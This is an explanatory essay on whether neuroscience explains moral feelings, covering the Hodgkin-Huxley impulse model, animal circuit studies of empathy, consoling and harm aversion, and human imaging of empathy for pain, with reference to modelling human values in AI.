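# The brain mechanisms of morality, and what they mean for modelling human values

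## What does it mean to say that morality has a neural mechanism?

Moral neuroscience is the study of how brains produce moral feelings, judgments and conduct. Its evidence comes from patients with brain damage, brain imaging and animal experiments. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, by May, Workman and colleagues, traces the field's modern form to the 1990s, when researchers concentrated on damaged brains and gut feelings. Imaging then drew attention to regions associated with reasoning, and recent work has turned to how people learn moral values. Some AI researchers follow the field because they want machines to act on human values, and an account of how the brain produces those values might give them something to model.

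Moral sentiments are feelings that bear on how others are treated, such as compassion, guilt and indignation. Some people in both fields think scientists understand, at a mechanical level, the neural activity behind the basic moral sentiments, but not how the brain integrates those feelings with beliefs, rules and self-interest to produce a judgment or an action.

Published statements tend to be more careful. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who has worked alongside neuroscientists for decades, comes closest to putting the two parts together in *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019). She lists some of the chemicals that support moral motivation (oxytocin, vasopressin, and the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids), but says that we know only "a little bit" about the wiring and that most of the details are missing. She says more bluntly that nobody understands well how social drives, the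 reward system and learned norms work together so that a person knows to lie in one situation and not in another.

Pfaff and Adolphs, in *Social Neuroscience*, report "striking successes" in analysing the circuits behind social behaviours, a broader category than moral feeling, but offer only speculation about the most complex behaviours. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay by an AI researcher, concedes that the neurophysiology of values is highly contentious because so little is known. Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, finds some truth in the talk of neural foundations for morality and a good deal of overstatement. So people who take the brain seriously already dispute the confident part of the claim, which is about feelings. Much of the dispute is about what "a mechanical level" means, since it could refer to the electrical impulse, a circuit of nerve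 cells, or the sentiment itself.

### From moral sentiment to the social brain

The idea that morality grows out of feeling is much older than neuroscience. David Hume argued around 1740 that reason alone does not move people to act, and that they tell virtue from vice by a sentiment of approval or disapproval. Adam Smith proposed a mechanism for this sentiment in 1759. He argued that we feel with others by imagining ourselves in their place, and that we judge our own conduct as an impartial spectator would. In 1871, Charles Darwin offered a biological account. He proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, which humans share with other species, would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough.

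Churchland argues that the brain circuits for attachment are a platform for morality, though not the whole of it. They give mammals and birds the basic impetus to be social, and so to be moral, and reward and learned norms then shape that impetus into particular conduct. On her account, humans have more neurons than chimpanzees or rats but the same brain structures, none of which is specific to morality.

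Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose a similar division for AI. They break human values down into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution, and warn against equating mammalian values with human ones. On either view, a complete account of the attachment circuits would leave a large part of morality unexplained.

### The neural impulse

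A neural impulse, or action potential, is the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell signals to others. It depends on ion channels, proteins that span the cell's membrane and have a pore that lets charged atoms (ions) through. At rest, mostly potassium channels are open, and the inside of the cell sits at around −70 millivolts relative to the outside, according to *Axonal Computations*.

1. Input from other cells makes the inside of the cell less negative.
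2. Sodium channels respond to the change in voltage by opening. Sodium flows in, and its positive charge makes the inside less negative still, which opens more sodium channels.
3. Below a certain voltage, the threshold, the outward flow of potassium cancels the inward flow of sodium and the cell settles back to rest. Above it, the sodium current outruns the potassium current and the voltage shoots up.
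4. Within a few milliseconds a slower gate closes the sodium channels, while potassium channels open and potassium flows out. The voltage falls again. Until the sodium gates reset, the cell cannot fire.
5. Current from the active stretch of the axon, the cell's long fibre, brings the next stretch to threshold, and so the impulse travels. At the far end it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter into the synapse, the junction with the next cell. The transmitter opens channels there and moves that cell towards its own threshold or away from it.

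Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the electrical part on the giant axon of the squid and published it in 1952. Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025), in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, retrace the experiments. Hodgkin and Huxley held the membrane at a fixed voltage and measured the current that crossed it, which ran inward at first and then outward. When they replaced the sodium outside the axon with choline, which cannot cross, the inward current vanished. What remained was the potassium current, and by subtracting it from the total they obtained the sodium current. They fitted both with an equation for the total current *I*:

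*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*Na *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*Na) + *g*K *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*K) + *g*L (*V* − *E*L)

Here *V* is the voltage and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for sodium (Na), potassium (K) or a small constant leak (L), and each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured charged particles in the membrane, four of which had to shift before potassium could pass. If each has probability *n* of having shifted, the probability that all four have is *n*⁴. This is about 6 per cent at *n* = 0.5 and 66 per cent at *n* = 0.9, which is why the measured current rises slowly at first and then steeply. For sodium, they needed three such particles (*m*³) and one more (*h*) that blocks the path again.

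The model reproduced the time course of the impulse, its threshold, its propagation and the pause before a cell can fire again, as *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts. It also predicted that charged particles moving inside the membrane would themselves make a tiny current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current and failed to find it; others recorded it some twenty years later, at about 2 per cent of the peak sodium current. The 1952 papers do not mention ion channels. Later researchers found the channel proteins, cloned them and determined their atomic structure. *Spark or Sound* describes a continuing debate about the physical nature of the impulse, but by any ordinary standard scientists know how the impulse works.

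The equation describes a nerve impulse regardless of the behaviour it serves. The squid uses its giant axon to jet away from danger, and the same kind of impulse runs through the brain of someone comforting a child and of someone robbing a shop. Defending the claim about moral feelings by pointing to the impulse therefore establishes only something true of all neural activity, including activity that nobody can yet explain.

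### From the impulse to the sentiment

A circuit is a set of identified nerve cells and their connections that carries out a definable function. Progress in understanding circuits has been uneven. Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, points out that evolution has conserved the components of nervous systems (the transmitters, the synapses, the types of neuron) and, among vertebrates, the large-scale layout of regions. He writes that the data do not yet exist to show whether it has also conserved what lies between these two levels, the computations that circuits perform. More is known about particular behaviours in particular animals, and experiments on rodents provide the best evidence that anyone has traced something like a moral feeling to identified cells.

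Explaining a sentiment takes still more. To feel indignant at an insult, a person has to recognise it as one, and genes cannot specify in advance what an insult will sound like in Portuguese. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute treats this as the central difficulty in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). In his view, the brain learns its whole picture of the world within a lifetime, as a mass of unlabelled data, yet certain states of that picture must somehow trigger the right innate reaction. He sketches how this could happen, but says that the neuron groups in the "compassion / spite circuit" of his related essay *Social drives 1* are hypothetical. This suggests that the mechanism of compassion in people is not yet known.

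The word "moral" may also not pick out anything in particular in the brain. Greene and Young (2020) hold that morality has "few, if any, neural mechanisms of its own", and they compare it to the category of vehicles. Sailing boats, bicycles and nuclear submarines are grouped together because of what they are for, though they have little in common inside. If Greene and Young are right, each moral feeling and each moral decision may have a mechanism, but morality as a whole would not have a single one. The two-part claim can still be true if it is read as applying to compassion, guilt and the rest separately.

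### Levels of explanation and grades of evidence

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a nervous system. *Towards a General Theory of Neural Computation Based on Prediction* restates them as the goal of the computation, the way the system achieves it, and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Suppose someone must decide whether to tell a friend a painful truth. The goal is to determine which choice is better, given the friend's feelings and the wrongness of lying. The brain could use any of several procedures to do this. It might score both options and choose the higher, or it might apply a rule against lying unless some feeling is strong enough to override it. The physical mechanism is the cells that carry the scores, the rule or the feeling. The two procedures will often produce the same answer, so people's behaviour may not show which one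 the brain is using. The Hodgkin-Huxley model belongs to the physical level, and either procedure could run on the nerve impulses it describes.

Evidence about the brain also comes in grades. Most of what follows in this field concerns four regions, whose roles are roughly these:

- The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is active during one's own pain and at the sight of another's.
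- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe, contributes to valuing options and choosing between them.
- The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, supports reasoning about what others believe and intend.
- The amygdala, a pair of almond-shaped structures deep in the brain, helps to assess what a stimulus signifies, for instance whether it is a threat.

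A 2013 review, *How does morality work in the brain?*, concludes that no region is uniquely related to morality.

Correlation is the weakest grade of evidence. Researchers record from cells or use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In a study reported by UC Santa Barbara, 64 people in a scanner rated short descriptions of moral violations and breaches of convention. Activity in several regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the TPJ, differed between the two kinds of judgment. But participants also took longer to rate the moral violations, so some of the difference in activity may come from harder thinking.

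To show that a region is necessary, researchers have to remove or disrupt it and see what fails. May and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liane Young and her collaborators disrupted the TPJ with magnetic pulses through the skull. Participants then judged failed attempts at harm less harshly, apparently because they gave less weight to the attacker's intention. The effects of damage can also be misleading, though. Patients with vmPFC lesions struggle to decide how to treat other people, but they also struggle with choices in card games and about where to have dinner, which suggests that the region matters for decisions in general.

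Sufficiency is the hardest to establish. To show it, researchers must switch on the cells without their usual trigger and see the behaviour appear. They can do this with some precision in animals, but only crudely and rarely in people.

Even showing that a brain region is necessary for moral judgment does not explain how the brain produces it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She picks out the few with faulty displays and finds that all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

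### What would count as knowing

A mechanism is an account of parts, activities and organisation that lets us predict a behaviour and alter it. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse sets a high standard, perhaps an unfairly high one for anything as complicated as guilt, but even a somewhat lower standard would exclude an area of activity on a brain scan.

Compassion can serve as the test case for moral feelings. Researchers would have to identify cells that respond to another's distress, and show that the response is not just alarm at a noise or fear for oneself. Silencing those cells should abolish comforting but leave other social behaviour largely intact, and activating them should produce comforting when nobody is in distress. The researchers should then be able to predict from the circuit's wiring and activity how much a subject will help, and how much it will sacrifice to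 do so, in a situation they have not yet tried. If the subjects are mice, these results would explain a precursor, an animal response that resembles part of a moral sentiment but has not been shown to be one. Explaining compassion itself would also require evidence that the corresponding cells in people have the same function, and that what people report feeling changes when the activity of those cells changes.

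An explanation of integration can be tested on a decision in which several considerations conflict, such as Churchland's example of when to lie. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, suggest that the vmPFC may be the main integrative centre of an innate moral sense, and May and colleagues likewise describe it as a hub where feelings are weighed against other considerations. Both proposals concern where integration happens, but an explanation would also have to state the procedure. It would use separate measurements of a person's feeling for a friend, her belief about what he wants to know, her commitment to honesty and her own interest in avoiding a scene to predict whether she lies to him, in cases other than those used to build the explanation. It would also predict how much her choice shifts when an experimenter weakens one of those signals in the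 brain. The TPJ experiment is a small step in this direction, since disrupting a region linked to intentions changed the weight that people gave to intentions. However, it gave only the direction of the change in one kind of judgment. A theory of integration would have to give the size of the change across many kinds of judgment, and the rule by which the other considerations made up the difference.

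## Which moral feelings have been traced to circuits in animals?

Researchers usually have to open the skull to switch identified cells on and off, so nearly all the causal evidence about moral feeling comes from rats, mice, voles and monkeys. In these animals, they have studied precursors of moral feeling: distress at another's pain, helping and consoling, and attachment to a mate or to young. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and the most detailed circuit was reported only in October 2026.

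A few methods recur in these studies. Muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, temporarily silences a whole region. To target one type of cell, researchers use a virus to give those cells a light-sensitive protein, then drive or silence them through an optical fibre (optogenetics), or they give the cells a receptor that responds only to a particular drug (chemogenetics). They also stain brain tissue for c-Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after heavy firing. Staining shows which cells were active, but not whether the behaviour depended on them.

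### Distress at another's pain

A rat that watches another rat receive electric shocks will often freeze, even though it hasn't been shocked itself. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for the cells behind this response in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which is also active in people who see others in pain. They implanted probes in 17 male rats, then had each one observe from a platform while a second rat received foot shocks. In a control condition, the shock went into a grid beside the second rat instead. In other sessions the observer was alone, and the researchers used a heat laser on its paws or tail to cause pain, or a tone it had learned to associate with shocks to cause fear.

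The researchers could follow 84 single cells, from 13 of the rats, through all the sessions. Of these, 59 fired more when the other rat got a shock than when the grid did. Among those 59, 28 also fired to the painful laser, where about three would be expected by chance. Fourteen fired to the tone, and only 3 fired to both the laser and the tone. Carrillo and colleagues call a cell an emotional mirror neuron if it responds both when an animal observes an emotion and when it has the emotion itself. The shocked rats squeaked and jumped, which probably set off the observers' cells. The laser did not make the observers squeak in this way, so the cells were not simply responding to the same noise both times.

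The same cells could still encode the two experiences differently, so the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate, from the firing of 69 cells, how strong a shock the other rat had received. They then applied the model, without retraining, to sessions in which the observer felt the laser, and its estimates correlated with the laser's intensity at 0.66. A model trained on the laser sessions did poorly at estimating the other rat's shock (0.13), unless the researchers restricted it to the 11 cells that responded clearly to both kinds of pain. So only some of the ACC's pain cells seem to encode an animal's own pain and another's in the same way.

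To test whether the region is necessary, Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol into the ACC of six rats and salt water into the ACC of eight others. The muscimol rats froze much less when another rat was shocked, though still more than at baseline. They froze as much as the other rats when they heard the tone, so the drug had not made them incapable of freezing or of fear in general. But muscimol silences every cell it reaches, so the experiment shows that the region matters without showing that its mirror neurons do.

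Carrillo and colleagues also note that pain and a warning tone differ in how arousing and how imminent they are, so cells that seem selective for pain may be responding to one of these differences. The observer rats had themselves been shocked some weeks earlier, because rats without that experience show little distress at the sight of another rat in pain. The researchers suspect that a rat learns to associate squeaks with pain by hearing its own squeaks when it is hurt. If so, part of the response to others' pain is learned rather than innate. A rat may also become distressed by another's distress without understanding that the distress is the other rat's.

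After an hour with a cagemate in inflammatory pain, a healthy mouse becomes more sensitive to pressure on its own body. Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain*, traced this to nerve fibres that run from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) to the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Raising or lowering activity in these fibres affected the transfer of pain to the bystander. The fibres also carried the opposite effect, in which a mouse becomes less sensitive after time with a cagemate on morphine. In their review, *Social circuits and their dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder*, Sato, Nakai and colleagues (2023) report that the transfer of fear depends instead on fibres from the ACC to the basolateral amygdala. Mice that lack one type of calcium channel only in the ACC are also poor at learning to fear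 something by watching another mouse suffer from it.

This finding distinguishes two outputs of one brain region by their functions, so it is more informative than a map of active regions. But the bystander only develops sore paws and has not yet helped another animal.

### Giving up a preferred lever

Harm aversion is a better candidate for a moral feeling, because it affects what an animal chooses. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that gave equal amounts of food. Rats used their preferred lever less once it also shocked a rat next door. The effect did not depend on the rats' sex or on whether the neighbour was familiar. It was stronger in rats that had experienced pain themselves.

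The rats varied a good deal around the average. Langley (2020), reporting the experiment for *National Geographic*, wrote that "several of the rats", not all of them, changed levers. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025) recount in *Exploring rodent prosociality* that the aversion weakened when the harmful lever gave just three pellets and the harmless one gave one. In a later version by Hess and colleagues, rats chose between food with a shock for the neighbour and no food with no shock, and females delivered more shocks than males.

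Rats have also shown reluctance to shock a neighbour when given only one lever. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, nine rats pressed a lever for a reward, and a sound signalled beforehand whether the press would also shock the rat itself, its neighbour or nobody. According to a later review, *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, they pressed less often and more slowly when the neighbour would be shocked than when nobody would.

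Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues then silenced the ACC with a drug, and harm aversion fell. The rats' behavioural flexibility was unaffected, so they had not simply become stuck pressing one lever. Together with the muscimol result on freezing, this makes a reasonable case that rats need the ACC both to be disturbed by another's pain and to act on it. Neither experiment identifies which cells in the ACC are responsible, or how their activity offsets the appeal of a food pellet.

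### Consoling a cagemate

Mice groom companions that are hurt or frightened, and this calms the companion. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, traced this behaviour through three brain regions. They injected a bee-venom peptide into the nape of one mouse, where it could not lick or groom itself, and put it with a cagemate. The cagemate soon began grooming the injured mouse and licking the injury. When the researchers mixed a local anaesthetic into the injection, the cagemate groomed less, so it was responding to the pain rather than to the smell of venom or the needle mark.

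The circuit begins in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus, where certain cells make vasopressin, a chemical closely related to oxytocin. Their fibres release vasopressin in the central medial amygdala, where it makes cells with the V1a receptor fire. Those cells send fibres to the ventral tegmental area, which is part of the reward system. Recordings from the helper's amygdala show that the V1a cells become more active when the helper first investigates a mouse in pain than when it investigates an unhurt one. Their activity rises further each time the helper starts grooming the mouse in pain, and falls when the helper grooms itself.

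Geng and colleagues interrupted this chain at several points:

- Mice born without the V1a receptor groomed their hurt cagemates less, although their general sociability and their own sensitivity to pain were normal.
- Reducing the receptor in the central medial amygdala of otherwise normal mice had a similar effect. Reducing it in the hypothalamus or the ventral tegmental area did not affect grooming.
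- Killing the vasopressin cells, or the amygdala cells that respond to them, made mice slower to groom and made them groom for less time.
- Silencing the amygdala cells with light for ten seconds promptly suppressed grooming that the mouse had begun by itself.

Mice that had lost the amygdala cells still groomed themselves and approached other mice as usual. But they groomed a cagemate less when it returned from a series of foot shocks, so the cells' role extends beyond cases involving bee venom.

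The researchers then used light to activate the amygdala cells. During the 17 seconds of light, mice approached and groomed their companions, including those that were not in pain. They licked the nape only if it was injured. Control mice, which had the optical fibre but no light-sensitive protein, hardly groomed. Stimulating the nerve fibres that run from the amygdala cells to the ventral tegmental area also produced grooming, even when an anaesthetic had silenced the cells themselves, so the signal did not need to pass back through the amygdala.

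This comes close to meeting the test that the previous section set for compassion, but mice that lost the cells still comforted others, only less. The optogenetic tests used only four or five mice each, though with dozens of trials. The main figures for behaviour come from males, although activating the amygdala cells worked in females too.

When Geng and colleagues stimulated the amygdala cells of a mouse that was alone, it made rhythmic licking movements at nothing, so the cells may drive tongue movements as much as any wish to comfort. But stimulation did not make mice lick or groom themselves. Stimulating the vasopressin cells, one step earlier in the chain, produced very little licking in an empty box and still made mice groom a hurt cagemate, though later and more weakly. Another experiment could settle the matter by testing whether stimulated mice will press a lever to relieve a cagemate,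 with no licking involved.

### Mice that tend the unconscious

In 2025 two groups reported that mice do something that looks like first aid. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, put mice with an anaesthetised cagemate. The bystanders sniffed and groomed it and licked its eyes, but mostly they took its tongue in their teeth and tugged repeatedly. The ten anaesthetised mice with a bystander regained the ability to right themselves sooner than the nine left alone. When the experimenters pinched anaesthetised mice, pinching the tongue sped up recovery, but pinching a paw or the back did not.

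Cao and colleagues traced the bystander's behaviour to cells in the thalamus that connect to inhibitory cells in the nucleus accumbens. Chemogenetic activation of this pathway increased the tugging, and inhibition reduced it. Both results are evidence that the pathway contributes to the tugging, but the meaning of that behaviour is in dispute.

W. Sun and colleagues described similar behaviour in *Science* the same year, and Arakawa (2025) criticised their experiment in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, a position mice rarely adopt, and drew equally recognisable responses. The "sleeping" mice lay on their bellies and drew little response. Posture therefore varied along with the condition the experiment was meant to isolate. Arakawa suggests that an upturned, open mouth is enough to trigger ordinary grooming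 and the removal of debris, with no intention to revive anyone. He adds that mice also sometimes eat their young, and nobody infers a murderous motive from that.

Cao's group found that mice did not tug the tongues of dead mice, which counts against this explanation if the dead and anaesthetised mice lay in the same posture. The two experiments gave conflicting results for dead mice. Until someone varies posture and consciousness separately, the safest description is that mice respond to a limp cagemate in a way that happens to wake it.

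### What monkeys lose without the ACC

Rodents in these experiments nearly always face a companion in trouble. In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) studied how six rhesus monkeys treated another monkey that was not in trouble. A cue on a screen showed a monkey whether the juice on offer would go to itself, to a second monkey or to neither. It accepted the offer by looking at a target and refused by looking away. Before surgery, all six accepted more offers of juice for the other monkey than for nobody. They showed no such preference when a collecting jar replaced the second monkey.

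The researchers then destroyed the ACC in three of the monkeys with a toxin that kills cells but spares fibres passing through. With the old cues, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 13 percentage points to 6, which was not a statistically significant change, and each monkey still had a preference. With new cues, none of the three developed a preference in 40 sessions, while two of the three intact monkeys did. The lesioned monkeys had no trouble learning which new cue meant juice for themselves.

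Basile and colleagues conclude that the ACC is needed to learn a preference for another's reward, and that an established preference becomes partly independent of it, perhaps as a habit. A difference of two out of three monkeys versus none out of three is weak support for the word "necessary". Oddly, two of the lesioned monkeys also developed a slight tendency to give juice to the jar. The result still has some value because no animal in the room was suffering, so the ACC's role here is not alarm at another animal's distress.

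### Pair bonds without the oxytocin receptor

Attachment used to look like the most secure case. Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting bonds with a mate and raise their young together. Experimenters measure the bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger and timing how long it huddles with each. From the 1990s on, they found that giving oxytocin to the brain could make a vole prefer its partner, and that drugs blocking the oxytocin receptor could prevent this preference. Oxytocin became the standard example of a chemical basis for love, and comes first on Churchland's list of chemicals behind moral motivation.

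In 2023 researchers reported that prairie voles bred without a working oxytocin receptor still formed pair bonds. Geng and colleagues call this a strong argument that the receptor is not genetically essential for pair bonding or parenting in either sex.

There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the older work. The drugs may have acted on more than their target, since oxytocin and vasopressin are similar and so are their receptors. Or an animal that never had the receptor may develop another system in its place, while an adult whose receptor is suddenly blocked has no time to adapt. If the second explanation is correct, both results are right, because a normal vole relies on oxytocin to bond but a vole brain can develop a way to bond without it. Even so, the accepted mechanism would have led to the wrong prediction that voles without the receptor would not bond, and understanding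 a mechanism includes being able to predict such results.

The episode also helps in judging the vasopressin circuit. Besides studying mice born without the receptor, Geng and colleagues lowered its level in one region in adults, blocked it there with a drug, and killed or silenced the cells that carry it. The results were consistent. Mice bred without oxytocin consoled their cagemates normally.

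The anatomy behind care of the young is better established than the anatomy behind the pair bond. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, is essential for mammals to be motivated to care for infants. Their earlier work showed that mice fetch pups from an exposed platform only if a particular gene is expressed in this area.

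### Is the helper helping itself?

All these experiments measure behaviour, and an animal can help another for reasons unrelated to the other's welfare. It may want company, be curious about something strange, or find the other's distress unpleasant and want it to stop.

When helping brings two animals together, the helper may only want company. In a well-known task that Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues introduced in 2011, a rat learns to free another rat from a tube, and so gains a companion. The lever experiments avoid this problem, because the neighbour stays next door whichever lever the rat presses. Curiosity is also fairly easy to control for. Cao's mice took more interest in an anaesthetised cagemate than in a toy mouse. Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, compared 24 male mice that could be groomed after a stressful experience with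 20 that had been behind a mesh. The first group later groomed a stressed partner more but did not sniff it more, although curious mice should do more sniffing. They did not groom themselves more either, and tests on a smaller set of mice found no lasting difference in anxiety. Females showed no increase in grooming a partner.

It is much harder to rule out that animals help others to relieve their own distress, and some of the best evidence supports this explanation. When Geng and colleagues gave helpers a drug that blocks the start of the stress response, the helpers groomed less. Helpers behind a divider, which could see and smell a hurt cagemate but not touch it, had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone than helpers that could groom. More grooming was associated with lower levels in both animals. Stimulating the pathway to the ventral tegmental area kept the helper's hormone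 level near baseline, and mice preferred to be in a place where they received that stimulation. These results suggest that helpers are upset by another's pain and soothed by grooming. The lever results fit the same pattern, since a rat might well give up a little to avoid hearing its neighbour squeal.

Geng and colleagues also gave mice a choice between two cagemates, one in pain and one not, confined at opposite ends of a box. Normal mice spent more time near the one in pain. The simplest kind of self-interest does not easily explain this, since a mouse that only wanted to feel better could have stayed with the other one. Mice born without the V1a receptor avoided the cagemate in pain, so the receptor seems to help turn distress into approach.

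Prokofeva and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to make helping unpleasant to a degree that experimenters can measure. They define altruism as behaviour that benefits the receiver and disadvantages the performer. Mice dislike water, so the team put pups on the far side of a pool and tested ten mothers and ten virgin females with some experience of pups. Both groups became more reluctant to enter as the water got deeper, and both crossed sooner and more often when pups were on the other side. At the greatest depth, 20 millimetres, six of the virgins and five of the mothers still brought pups back, and the virgins did so more readily although the pups were not theirs. In a second task, mice that chewed open a closed tube always went on to retrieve pups, so they were not simply attracted to the tube.

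Crossing water to reach the pups shows that the mice wanted something badly, but not what they wanted. Female mice find pups attractive, so they may have crossed for their own pleasure rather than for the pups' safety. The only brain evidence from this task is c-Fos staining in four mice that rescued pups and three that did not.

Christian Keysers, who led the lever experiments, said that his team does not know whether the rats were selfish or altruistic, and that we do not always know this about people either. His comments appeared in a statement from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, which Neuroscience News carried in *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*. People can at least report what they were thinking, but with animals we have to test the motive through behavior. An animal that helps in order to calm itself should stop helping once it has an easier way to calm down, such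 as a door to a quiet room, while an animal that cares about the other should keep helping. Offering that door, and then repeating the test with the vasopressin circuit silenced, would teach us more about compassion than showing again that grooming depends on a given cell type.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the missing sentiments

Consoling in mice has the strongest causal support, since researchers have both reduced it and produced it by manipulating identified cells along one pathway. Tongue-tugging also has causal support in both directions, though it may be a kind of grooming. There is good evidence that the ACC is necessary for distress at another's pain. The fibres from the ACC to the nucleus accumbens can strengthen or weaken the transfer of pain, but this does not show that they can create pain in a mouse whose cagemates are all well. For harm aversion, there is only evidence that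 a whole brain region is necessary. The best-known candidate for the pair bond failed a test of whether it is necessary. None of these findings yet lets anyone calculate how much an animal will help, or what it will give up, in a situation that experimenters have not tried.

No comparable circuit appears to be known for fairness, guilt or indignation. Rodents do behave in ways that bear on fairness. Charron and colleagues describe experiments in which rats avoid pressing a lever that would give them five pellets and their partner none, so that both keep getting one. They also describe experiments in which rats help partners that have helped them. But these behaviours need not involve a sense of fairness. The mice that Sun, Hong and Wu studied groomed a new partner as much as the one that had earlier groomed them, which looks more like a general readiness to groom than repayment.

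An experimenter studying guilt would have to separate distress at a harm from distress at having caused it. One could compare a rat that has just shocked its neighbour with a rat that has watched a machine deliver the same shock, look for cells that fire only in the first rat, and test whether silencing them changes how it treats the neighbour afterwards. Indignation would be even harder to study, because the animal would have to react to how one individual treats another, and react differently when the treatment breaks a rule, and it is not obvious what would count as a rule for a mouse.

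## Do the same circuits produce moral feeling in people?

The experiments on mice and monkeys used viruses, toxins and optical fibres that nobody may put into a healthy volunteer's brain. To find out whether people feel for others through the same circuits, researchers scan them, give them drugs, or study patients whose illness has changed their brains. They have mostly studied empathy for pain, because they can deliver pain in measured amounts and already know a good deal about how the brain registers it.

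### One's own pain and another's in the scanner

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues published the first imaging study of empathy for pain. They scanned women whose partners sat beside the scanner, while signals on a screen showed which of the two would receive a painful shock. According to the summary in *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the ACC and the anterior insula (the front part of a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain) became active whether the pain was the woman's or her partner's, as did the cerebellum and the brainstem. The somatosensory cortex, which registers where on the body a sensation is, became active only when the pain was her own. The usual interpretation, according to *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, is that people seemed to share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

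Later results were less consistent. Singer's team had found the dorsal (upper) part of the ACC active only during a woman's own pain, but Morrison and colleagues found it active both when people's fingertips were pricked and when they then saw another hand being pricked. Other researchers did find signs that the sensory and motor systems respond to another's pain. Differences in method may explain some of this, because a picture of an injured hand is more likely to activate the somatosensory cortex than a symbol signalling a shock. Most people, though, focused on the overlap and treated it as evidence that we understand another's pain by partly experiencing it ourselves.

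### Reading a feeling off an active region

That conclusion rests on a reverse inference, from "this region is active" to "this person is having the experience that activates it". The inference is reliable only if little else activates the region. Suppose one experiment in ten is about pain, and a region is active in 90 per cent of those experiments and 40 per cent of the rest. Out of a hundred experiments, the region will be active in 9 of the 10 on pain and in 36 of the other 90. Someone who infers pain from the activity will be right 9 times out of 45, or one time in five.

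The figures are invented, but the problem does arise with these two regions. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, cite an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and dorsal ACC were among the areas most often active, whatever the task. They also point out that the parts of the dorsal ACC thought to encode pain can become active in people born unable to feel it, so reverse inference from those scans would lead to the conclusion that these people were in pain.

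### Does overlap amount to a shared code?

Two experiences can activate the same region through different cells, or through the same cells in different combinations. To look more closely, Krishnan and colleagues used patterns of activity over the whole brain. Such a pattern assigns a weight to each voxel (a small cube of the brain image), and adding up the weighted activity gives a single score. An existing pattern gave scores that rose with the intensity of a person's own pain. They used machine learning to find another whose scores rose with the intensity of observed pain.

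Their 28 participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. They also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. The pattern for one's own pain distinguished the highest heat from the lowest in every participant, but it identified the worse injuries in only 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The pattern for observed pain, always tested on someone whose data had not been used to build it, identified the worse injuries in everyone but did no better than chance with heat. The weights of the two patterns were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) across about 104,000 voxels. The pattern for observed pain included the TPJ and other regions associated with thinking about people's minds, as well as the amygdala.

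This is good evidence that seeing an injury is not a faint version of being injured, but weaker evidence that the two share nothing. Pictures and heat reach the brain through different senses, which might explain the result, although it held when the researchers left out the visual cortex. Krishnan and colleagues also trained separate local patterns for felt and observed pain in the regions where the overlap had appeared, and neither predicted the other kind of pain. The more serious problem is that in the dorsal ACC, the pattern for observed pain barely predicted observed pain itself (57 per cent), so it could hardly be expected to predict felt pain. The researchers also concede that their method was not designed to maximise sensitivity to a shared code.

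The rat experiments gave the opposite result. When Carrillo and colleagues trained a model on the firing of ACC cells while a rat watched another being shocked, the model also worked when the observer itself was in pain. A voxel averages over a very large number of cells, so a scanner could easily miss a minority that respond both to one's own pain and to another's. The human and animal findings may therefore be compatible, though nobody has shown that they are.

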